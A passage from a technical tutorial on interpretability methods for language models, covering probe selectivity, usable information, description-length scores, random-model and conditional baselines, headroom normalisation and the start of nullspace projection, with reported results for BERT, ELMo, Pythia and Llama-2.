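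By the data-processing inequality, BERT's vectors cannot contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues add that the vectors contain just as much, as long as no two sentences produce the same vectors. This condition almost certainly holds when vectors consist of hundreds of finely graded numbers, and someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from its vectors. We would therefore learn nothing about BERT from a perfect probe, which would only measure how far English sentences determine their tags.

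Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the task is simpler than real language. A lookup table with no trained weights reaches the highest possible score. Choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorising, although people learn words partly by memorising them.

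Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They suspected that the probe was combining separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, and so misrepresenting how ELMo encodes these properties. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe made fewer errors overall, so researchers who rely on it will be misled less often.

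*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's score on a control task depends only on the probe. The representation also contributes, by making words easy or hard to recognise. The paper's method trains a prompt that gets the language model itself to produce the part of speech. This method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the paper, but another of the paper's experiments suggested the opposite.

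This is a good reason not to choose a probe by selectivity alone, and not to treat a difference in selectivity between two models as a property of their grammar. The control score is still useful, because a score of 93%, whatever its cause, shows that this probe could have reached a high score on these vectors by memorising words.

### Total and usable information

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the reply that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, even though it adds none. Their results support this reply. In six of the eleven languages they tested, the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT than for fastText, a set of static word vectors. For Basque, the cross-entropy was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 with fastText, and a higher cross-entropy means a lower estimate of the information. BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's,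 since they identify the word and carry other information too. The researchers trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the best, but with limited data even the best network could not extract all the information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that takes the probe's limits into account. The researcher first specifies a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about T is then the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

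H_V(T | R) = lowest average of −log₂ f[R](T), over all f in V

Here f[R](T) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct tag. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing R instead of nothing (∅):

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it equals R² times the variance of the outcome. The R² of a linear probe for tree depth is therefore a measure of usable information.

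Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. The encrypted message contains as much information as the original for a reader with unlimited computing power, but almost none for a reader who cannot break the code, so decrypting it gives the second reader information they could not use before.

An invented example shows the same effect in a model. Layer 1 has two independent units, a and b, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. A noun is plural when the two have the same sign. Layer 2 has one unit whose value is a × b.

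| Layer | Usable by linear probes | Usable by probes with a hidden layer | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

At layer 1, neither unit alone is related to the label, so the best logistic regression gives both labels a probability of one half. At layer 2, logistic regression can predict the label with a single weight. A researcher using only the nonlinear probe would miss what changed between the layers. With only the linear probe, they might conclude that layer 1 contains no information about number.

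The definition does not determine which family is right. A linear family is suited to testing whether information is in a simple form, and a powerful one to testing whether someone could recover a sensitive attribute by any means. The choice also depends on what the researcher wants to learn about the model's structure. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) judges probes by their estimates of mutual information, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend, but acknowledges a mismatch between this criterion and its aim of finding out whether a feature is concentrated in a few units or spread over many.

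### Description length

Usable information assumes that the researcher has found the best predictor in the family, and ignores how much data this took. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) use a score that includes this effort. They imagine a sender who has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

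Without a probe, the uniform code uses log₂ K bits for each of K equally likely labels. If the sender and receiver share a trained probe, a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives it. A label with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit. But the receiver does not start with a trained probe, so the code length must also include the bits needed to obtain one.

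The online code does this by sending the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with the uniform code. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For blocks ending at labels t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A probe that predicts well after a few examples makes the later blocks cheap.

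Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, each one of 17 tags. The uniform code needs 10,000 × log₂ 17 bits, or 40.9 kilobits (kbits). The table gives invented online code lengths for the real tags and for a control task.

| Labels sent | Labels used for training | Real tags: bits per label | Real tags: total | Control task: bits per label | Control task: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | none | 4.09 | 409 | 4.09 | 409 |
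| 101 to 1,000 | 100 | 2.00 | 1,800 | 4.00 | 3,600 |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 3,200 | 2.50 | 10,000 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.52 | 2,600 | 1.50 | 7,500 |
| All | | | 8,009 | | 21,509 |

The real tags take 8.0 kbits to encode, about a fifth of the length of the uniform code, and the random tags take 21.5 kbits. The probe may eventually predict both well, but it needs many more examples to learn the random tags because it has to learn each word's tag separately.

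Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Weights that need little precision take few bits, and training removes hidden values whose weights take more bits than they save in encoding the labels. They tested both codes on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's data and larger nonlinear probe. Each cell in the table below gives the result for the real tags, then for the control task.

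| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, the two accuracies are less than six points apart, but the control task needs more than five times as many bits. The often-cited figures of 85 and 470 kbits come from the variational code, though Truong, for example, quotes them without naming it. The online code gives 96 and 515 kbits, which supports the same conclusion. Accuracy and code length differ a little less than these figures suggest, since an accuracy of 91.9% means about three times as many errors as one of 97.5%.

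At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This is reasonable because a random tag depends only on the word, which the vector identifies, while a real tag can also depend on context, which is not available at layer 0. Voita and Titov, however, call this a failure of accuracy as a measure. Codelength also measures the effort needed to learn the tags, which is greater for the random ones.

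The size of the trained probes shows the same difference. The variational method started with two hidden layers of 1,000 values each. For layer 1 of the language model, it kept 55 and 35 of them for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a small probe by hand, while the variational method determines the size during training.

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings at layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. Accuracy was higher at layer 1 than at layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% against 97.48%), while codelength clearly distinguished the two layers.

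Codelength still depends on the type of probe, the training procedure and the size of the blocks. It also grows with the number of labels, so researchers can compare total codelengths only on the same labelled data. To compare results across datasets, they can report compression, which is the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the probe's code. In the invented example, compression is 5.1 for the real tags and 1.9 for the control task.

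### What a failed probe shows

A low score does not show that a representation lacks a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists drawing that conclusion among the inappropriate uses of probing. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that the information is nearly always present if the sentence determines the feature. The main exception, in GPT-type models, is a feature that depends on later words.

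A failed probe can have several other explanations, and most of them are possible to check:

- **The wrong layer or token.** The feature may be easier to read elsewhere, so the researcher should probe every layer and, for split words, the last piece as well as the first.
- **Too little training data.** If the score is still rising when the training set grows from a half to the whole, more data may turn the failure into a success.
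- **A nonlinear encoding.** *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. A probe with a hidden layer may succeed where a linear one fails.
- **Failed training.** Units with extreme activations, an unsuitable penalty or a poor optimiser can ruin a probe, as probably happened to Li and Subramani's nonlinear probe on the first layer of a Qwen model.

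*Refit the Probe* shows how to check for a nonlinear encoding. In one set of Transformers, linear probes for a depth feature scored only 0.560 and 0.572 at layers 2 and 3. Probes with one hidden layer scored even lower, at 0.525 and 0.517, so the weak result was not due to the restriction to linear probes. A larger network could still possibly decode the feature.

A positive control helps test the whole procedure. The researcher trains the same probe, with the same amount of data, on a feature it should be able to predict, such as whether a word is a noun. If this probe fails too, the fault probably lies in the procedure. A stricter version adds an artificial signal to the vectors and weakens it until the probe no longer detects it, to find the smallest effect the experiment could have detected.

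The conclusion should then state the limits of the test. With 1,000 test sentences and two equally common labels, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% interval of about 47% to 53%. The researcher can report that linear probes trained on 4,000 sentences at layer 8 are unlikely to exceed 53% accuracy, which is a much weaker claim than that the model does not encode the feature.

### Which probes to report together

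For a word-level feature, it is useful to train at least a linear probe and a small nonlinear one, each with a control task. Barez and colleagues also recommend using control tasks and the simplest adequate probe, and reporting results for every layer, several random seeds and different data splits. The control probe should have the same penalty and training procedure as the real one, because a control probe with a different penalty measures the capacity of a different probe.

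The combination of results is more informative than any one score:

| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High score, low control score | Similar score | The feature is easy to read linearly, and memorised words are an unlikely explanation |
| High score, high control score | Similar score | Memorised words could explain the result, so test on new word types |
| Low score | High score, low control score | The encoding may be nonlinear |
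| Low score | High score, high control score | The nonlinear probe may have learned the task itself |
| Low score | Low score | Inconclusive until the other explanations have been checked |

High selectivity rules out only one explanation. A probe for a word's depth could have a low control score and still rely on the word's position in the sentence. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they take high selectivity to show that the representation genuinely encodes the feature. The report should also include input-only and untrained-model baselines.

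Codelength is worth reporting alongside accuracy when two layers or models have nearly equal accuracy. The online code needs only the ordinary probe and about ten training runs on growing portions of the data, and these runs also give the learning curve that helps interpret a failure. For sentence-level features, which have no word-type control, the researcher can report codelength for the real labels and for labels shuffled among sentences of similar length.

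## Comparing with random models and with the input alone

A researcher can also keep the real labels, which a control task replaces, and swap the model's vectors for those of an untrained model or for simple properties of the text. If a probe scores as well on either replacement, its score on the real model is not evidence that the model learned the feature during training.

### What each baseline contains

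The majority-class score uses no information about the sentence. Beating it means only that the vectors contain something related to the labels.

If each word type has its own random vector, a probe can also use word identity. The vector's values are arbitrary, but they are the same every time the word occurs, so the probe can learn which label the word usually has. At best, it gives every word its most frequent label.

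Static word vectors add information about how each word is typically used, because words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. A probe can therefore guess the label of a word that is missing from its training data. The trained model's own lookup table can serve the same purpose, and like static word vectors, it contains no information about the words surrounding a word in a particular sentence.

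A researcher can keep the trained lookup table and give all the layers random weights. This adds context without anything the layers have learned, because random attention still mixes the neighbouring words' vectors into each token's vector. If the real model scores higher than this partly random one, the difference comes from training the layers.

In a fully untrained model, the lookup table is random too. Only the architecture remains, including the order of the words and the connections between tokens. A powerful enough probe could still, in principle, recover the text from the resulting vectors, by the same argument that Pimentel and colleagues made about BERT.

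### Untrained networks in 2018 and 2019

Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared several of these baselines in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They studied LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector after each word. They trained different LSTMs to predict words, translate, reproduce a sentence or predict the neighbouring sentences, and left others with random weights.

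Zhang and Bowman's probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It predicted each word's part-of-speech tag, out of 45, and its CCG tag, out of 1,327, in a corpus of about 50,000 newspaper sentences. CCG tags describe a word's syntactic role in detail. They also trained the probe on 10% and 1% of the training sentences. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The trained model is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences, and its row gives the accuracy for the better of its two layers.

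| Input to the probe | Part of speech: all data | 10% | 1% | CCG: all data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent tag (no probe) | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
| Random word vectors | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
| Trained word vectors | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.7 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
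| Trained language model | 96.9 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained LSTM was about 3 points behind the trained model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on CCG tags. The untrained network therefore achieved more than half of the trained model's improvement over the most-frequent-tag baseline. Training still halved the part-of-speech error rate, from 6.3% to 3.1%.

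With 1% of the data, the gap grew to 20 points for parts of speech and 23 for CCG tags, and the untrained LSTM fell below the most-frequent-tag baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of labels memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a vector, choosing from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The untrained LSTMs outperformed every trained one. Random layers therefore preserve the identity of nearby words well, and training loses some of that information but makes syntax easier to learn from few examples.

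The amount of probe training data can reverse a comparison. The untrained LSTM beat all the networks trained to reproduce sentences when the probe was trained on all the data, but lost to them when the probe was trained on 1% of it. The gap between a trained and an untrained model is therefore hard to interpret when measured at only one training set size, and researchers should report it for several.

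*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) uses random weights to combine trained word vectors into sentence vectors. The simplest of its three methods multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and pools the results, for example by taking the largest value in each dimension. The other two use recurrent networks with fixed random weights, one an LSTM and the other an echo state network.

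They trained logistic regressions on ten practical tasks, such as classifying sentiment or recognising paraphrases. On average, the best random method for each task scored 1.7 points below InferSent, a sentence encoder that learns from labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. Choosing the best of three random methods for each task favours them, but using the echo state network for every task would widen the gap to InferSent only to 1.8 points. Wieting and Kiela acknowledge that the comparison with SkipThought is less fair, because SkipThought used older word vectors.

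Vector size had a large effect. On a task that sorts questions by type, pooling the original 300-number word vectors gave 81.5% accuracy. Expanding them to 4,096 numbers with the random matrix gave 88.8%, close to the 90.8% for InferSent, which also has 4,096 units. A linear classifier has more weights when its input is longer, so Wieting and Kiela recommend giving the random baseline as many units as the model.

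### BERT against 100 random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the untrained-model baseline into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests. Several methods for studying neural networks have a similar weakness. For example, the paper cites Heap and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders and found apparently interpretable features in random Transformers.

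For a probe, the test has three steps:

1. Train the probe on the real model and record its score.
2. Reinitialise the model's weights at random B times, and train the same kind of probe on each random model.
3. Count how many of the B random models score at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed one) / (B + 1)

This is the permutation-test formula with random models in place of shuffled labels. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 random models, which is just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, and 1/101 (about 0.0099) with 100.

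The first experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At each layer of BERT, a linear probe on the average of the token vectors predicted whether the review was positive or negative. The probes at every layer did much better than random guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on 100 random reinitialisations of BERT, though their advantage over the random models tended to grow in the later layers.

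A probe can probably predict a review's sentiment from an untrained model because the average of random word vectors still depends on which words the review contains. A linear probe can learn that words such as "terrible" are negative.

The second experiment predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, which were the only ones significantly better than the random models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. A probe can read much of this information from the token embeddings, and can still read it after they pass through random layers. The comparison measures how much the trained model adds beyond this, which can be close to zero even in a layer from which parts of speech are easy to predict.

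Testing many layers raises the chance of a false positive, which is the salmon problem again. BERT has 13 sets of vectors, counting the lookup table, so a simple correction for 13 tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0038. A p-value that low requires at least 259 random models, so 100 are too few. Comparing the real model's best layer with the best layer of each random model is a single test and needs only 20 random models, but it only shows whether some layer stands out.

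A third experiment kept the trained lookup table and randomised only the layers. It used Pythia 160M, a GPT-type model, and ridge regression to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. So most of the geographical information that the probe found was already in the lookup table. A comparison with a fully untrained model could not have shown this, because that model's lookup table is random too.

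The paper reports a Z score of about 25 for the advantage over random layers at the end of the model. A Z score is a difference divided by the standard deviation of the null scores. If 100 random models score nearly the same, a small gain in R² can produce a large Z score, so researchers should report the gain as well.

The paper also suggests rotating the vectors at random as a null model. This can test a claim about individual units, but not the score of a linear probe, because rotation doesn't change that score.

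### Giving the probe the baseline as well

Researchers usually train one probe on the model's vector and another on a baseline, such as the static word vector, and subtract one score from the other. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this can hide information. A layer may distinguish the uses of ambiguous words but lose information about which word is present. A probe on that layer could then score lower than the baseline probe, even though the layer contains information that the baseline lacks.

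Suppose a text has 100 words, half of them nouns and half verbs. Ninety are words that can only be nouns or only be verbs. The other ten are ambiguous words such as "run", used equally often as nouns and verbs. The baseline vector b identifies the word. The model's vector h shows whether an ambiguous word is used as a noun or a verb, but contains no information about the other ninety words.

| Input to the probe | Correct among the 90 | Correct among the 10 | Total |
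|---|---|---|---|
| b | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| h | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| b and h together | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Subtracting the separate scores gives 55 − 95 = −40, which suggests that the model's vector is useless. Conditional probing compares two probes that both receive the baseline:

score on [b; h] − score on [b; 0]

The brackets mean joining the two vectors into one longer input, and 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces h. Here the result is 100 − 95 = 5, which is the number of ambiguous words that can only be resolved using h.

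Hewitt and Liang had left open whether layers differ in the syntax they encode or only in how easily a probe can recognise the word. Hewitt and colleagues studied this question with linear probes, using the word's vector from the lookup table as the baseline. The results table shows their findings for ELMo in bits of usable information.

| Feature | Separate probes: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
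|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Type of dependency link | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With separate probes, layer 2 scores 0.04 bits lower than layer 1 for both sets of part-of-speech tags. With conditional probing, the difference is only 0.02 bits for one set and 0.01 bits for the other. Much of the apparent decline was a loss of information that the lookup table already contained.

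The conditional score minus the ordinary difference equals the score on both vectors minus the score on h alone, so it measures how much of the baseline's information about the label the layer has lost. For the 17 tags, this loss is 0.02 bits at layer 1 and 0.04 bits at layer 2. In theory the loss cannot be negative, because a probe can ignore the extra input. But for sentiment at layer 1 it is −0.01 bits, so differences of 0.01 bits in the table are too small to interpret.

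The twelve layers of RoBERTa gave a similar result. With separate probes, part-of-speech information seemed to decline in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the information missing from the lookup table remained available much deeper into the network. Conditioning reduced the differences between layers for dependency links and made no difference for names and sentiment.

For a continuous feature, the conditional score is the unique R² of the model's vector, as in variance partitioning. A researcher studying tree depth could use sentence length as the baseline and measure how much adding the model's vector improves the prediction. The joined vector has more units, so the probe may overfit more, and the researcher should choose a new penalty when fitting it.

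Researchers still need the untrained-model baseline when they use conditional probing on the lookup table. An untrained LSTM improved on random word vectors by 13.8 points for CCG tags, because its vectors contain information about the neighbouring words. A positive conditional score can therefore come from the architecture. Researchers can check this by calculating the same score for an untrained model.

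### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe's score also depends on how predictable the feature is from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing every score between two reference points. The floor is the highest R² that anyone could reach with a stated set of simple inputs O, such as sentence length. The ceiling is the highest R² possible with the full input I:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

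ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here T is the feature. E[Var(T | O)] is the variance that remains, on average, among examples with the same simple inputs. Garg calls the distance between the two points the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the following invented example, the features are people's ratings of sentences. Raters disagree, so the text does not determine either rating completely.

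| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the feature | 4 | 4 |
| Variance left by the simple inputs | 2 | 3.6 |
| Floor | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Variance left by the full text | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ceiling | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probe's R² | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.10/0.40 = 25% | 0.50/0.80 = 62.5% |

The probe has the same R² for both features. For feature A, the simple inputs alone account for most of this score, and the probe recovers only a quarter of what the rest of the text could add, compared with well over half for feature B.

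Headroom can shrink either because the feature comes to depend almost entirely on the simple inputs, which raises the floor, or because the text becomes less informative about the feature, which lowers the ceiling.

Garg demonstrated the second case with small Transformers that combine the results of several simulated studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. On a different kind of data from the training data, the probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The data contained less information, and the probe recovered a similar share of it. Conditional probing without a ceiling would have made the representation look worse, because the gain over the simple inputs fell from 0.58 to 0.31 with linear probes.

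The same problem affects comparisons between languages or corpora. If sentence length almost entirely determines tree depth in one corpus but not in another, equal R² values mean different things in the two corpora.

### Place names and true statements

Garg also calculated floors for some well-known probing results, using only the text the models received. One was Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that linear probes can predict the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations on their names. For the floor, Garg counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name and trained ordinary regression models on the counts. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because it could not be estimated, since predicting a location from a name requires knowledge of the world.

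| Places | Floor from spelling | Probe's R²: 7B model | 70B model | Headroom recovered: 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |

Spelling alone accounts for a large part of the R² for the world and the United States, perhaps because names follow the local language and some of the strings include a state. The probes still do much better than spelling on both. For New York City, the R² from spelling alone has a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the larger model's score. Names that contain a borough or a number could explain that score, so it is not evidence that the model has a map of the city.

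The New York scores do not rule out such a map either. A probe on the 7B model's vector scores below the floor, perhaps partly because the vector has lost some of the spelling. The vector could still add information beyond the spelling, as h did in the example with ambiguous words. Garg acknowledges that the normalised score can understate what a representation adds, and describes a version based on conditional probing that avoids this.

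The second reanalysis concerns Marks and Tegmark's claim that language models represent whether a statement is true. The baseline was a classifier trained on the words and character sequences of each statement, without a language model. When it was trained and tested on the same kind of statement, its accuracy was close to chance on most datasets, but it was 97% to 99% accurate on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A statement that begins with a high number and continues with "is larger than" is usually true, so a classifier can succeed without comparing the two numbers.

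A different kind of statement makes a harder test, because the cues often no longer predict the label. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the floor and the published probes on Llama-2.

| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | Probe: 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller numbers | Spanish–English translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Locations of cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50 | 96 | 99 |
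| Locations of cities | The same with "not" | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| Larger numbers | Smaller numbers | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The first two rows are good evidence for Marks and Tegmark, since nothing the classifier learned from the wording carried over to translations. In the last row, the cues carry over but predict the wrong label, because a high first number now makes a statement false. The classifier got every statement wrong, and the 13B model's probe got 93% of them wrong. That probe had probably learned something closer to "the first number is high" than to "the statement is true". Garg does not calculate headroom for the last two rows, because a floor below chance isn't meaningful.

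### When the ceiling is a guess

The share of headroom a probe recovers depends on the ceiling, which researchers can rarely calculate. They can estimate it by training strong models on the full text, but these may miss patterns, which makes the estimate too low. In the case with an R² of 0.60, a floor of 0.50 and a true ceiling of 0.90, the probe recovers 25% of the headroom. With an estimated ceiling of 0.70, it would appear to recover 50%. Setting the ceiling to 1, as Garg did for the place names, overestimates it and gives 20%.

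For some linguistic features, the ceiling is easier to find. If a parser calculated tree depth from the sentence alone, the text fully determines the label, so the ceiling is 1. For human ratings, the ceiling cannot exceed the reliability of the labels. If a probe for human ratings has an R² of 0.50, the floor is 0.30 and the reliability is 0.64, the probe recovers 59% of the headroom with a ceiling of 0.64, but only 29% if the researcher assumes a ceiling of 1.

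Estimated floors are also uncertain. A text contains all the information in its own character sequences, so the floor for place names depends on how much the regression models can learn from the probe's training data. Stronger models or more examples would raise the floor and lower the share of headroom that the probe recovers. Errors in the floor and ceiling can shift the result in opposite directions, and Garg treats the percentages for the published probes as approximate.

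When the headroom is small, a score given as a percentage of it becomes unstable. Garg examined probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and social status from a conversation, and found floors of 92% to 98% accuracy. For education, the probe scored 96% and the floor was 97%, so a one-point shortfall became −24% of the headroom. In such cases the raw scores and their intervals are more informative.

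Choosing the simple inputs also takes judgement. A floor for tree depth could use sentence length alone, or could add punctuation or the number of verbs. Garg recommends stating the inputs before looking at the probe scores and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors, each with more inputs than the last.

### Other seeds and earlier checkpoints

Comparing one trained model with 100 random ones accounts for chance differences among the random models, but it doesn't measure how much the trained model's score would change with retraining. Chance affects both the initial weights and the order of the training data, and most published models exist in only one version.

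van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained the five smallest Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. Together with the original models, this gives ten versions of each size. Every version has 154 checkpoints, including the untrained model at step 0.

They probed these models for seven properties, including parts of speech, dependency links, names, sentiment and topic. The probe combined all the layers with learned weights. They recorded its macro-F1 and codelength, and divided the codelength by that of a probe on the untrained model. A ratio near 1 would mean training the model had made the labels no easier to learn.

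Both measures began to improve after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, and most scores had levelled off by 10,000 of the 143,000 steps. In the smallest models, some scores declined later. The curves were similar for different seeds and sizes. Between two sizes, macro-F1 scores had an average correlation of 0.99 across tasks and checkpoints. For most of these models, probe results from one training run are therefore a reasonable guide to another run's results.

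The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, in which the training loss suddenly jumped and accuracy on question-answering tasks dropped. A researcher who trained only one model of this size could easily have ended up with one of these runs. Training with several seeds also makes it easier to tell whether an odd result comes from a failed run, as Jalouzot and colleagues suspected was the case for the Pythia model they excluded.

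The checkpoints let researchers compare each trained model with its own starting point. If training had no effect on a probe's score, each run would be equally likely to end above or below its starting score, and the probability of ten improvements in ten runs would be 1 in 1,024. Such a result supports a claim about training models of this kind, which a test with only one trained model could not support.

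An early checkpoint can also serve as a baseline. After 1,000 steps, a model has learned which words are common but little about how they combine. If a probe scores the same on this checkpoint as on the finished model, the feature does not depend on anything the model learned later.

### Choosing a baseline

Few studies need all of these baselines. The choice depends on which other explanation of the probe's score is most plausible.

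| Baseline | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Majority-class score | One label is so common that guessing it works |
| Random vector for each word | The probe has memorised each word's usual label |
| Static word vectors | The word's typical use predicts the label without any context |
| Simple properties of the text, as a floor | Length, position, spelling or wording gives the label away |
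| Trained lookup table with random layers | The information is in the lookup table, and the trained layers add nothing |
| Fully untrained model | The architecture preserves enough of the text for the probe to learn the task |
| Conditional probe | The model's vector only repeats what the baseline already contains |
| Random rotation of the vectors | A finding about individual units would appear with any choice of axes |
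| Early checkpoint | The feature needs only what a model learns at the start of training |
| Other training seeds | The result is peculiar to one training run |

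## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can beat every baseline even if the model does not use the feature. Researchers can show this by training a model on a task that does not need the feature and then probing for it. To find out whether a particular model uses a feature, they remove the feature from its representations and measure whether its predictions get worse.

### Features that the task does not need

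Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks on only the 69,652 pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so it could not help a network choose an answer. They trained other networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then trained probes on both kinds of network to distinguish past from present. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the direct object.

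The table gives the probes' accuracy, in per cent, for a bidirectional LSTM that averages its hidden states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Feature | Feature varied in training | Feature held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

In all four types of network they tried, holding a feature constant lowered the probe's accuracy by less than 3 points.

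Most of the information about tense came from the static word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense for the LSTM fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The remaining accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense had varied in training. They conclude that networks encode features incidentally. However, a probe would also have some success on a network that only preserves which words occur, because the other verbs in a sentence usually share the main verb's tense. An untrained-model baseline would show how much of the 61.4% depends on training.

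Ravichander and colleagues also used an artificial task, which gave them more control. Networks had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a c at a random position after the first letter, where it did not affect the answer. Probes still detected the c well above chance. They did worse on networks with fewer units, although those networks were just as accurate on the task. A network with spare capacity may therefore retain information simply because training does not remove it.

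These experiments cannot show which features a language model uses. Almost any linguistic feature could help predict some words, so researchers can't easily find one that is useless for language modelling. They have to intervene on the trained model instead.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a removal method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

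1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature.
2. Remove from every vector the part that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than the majority-class score.

For a feature with two labels, the classifier has one weight vector w, and step 2 is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

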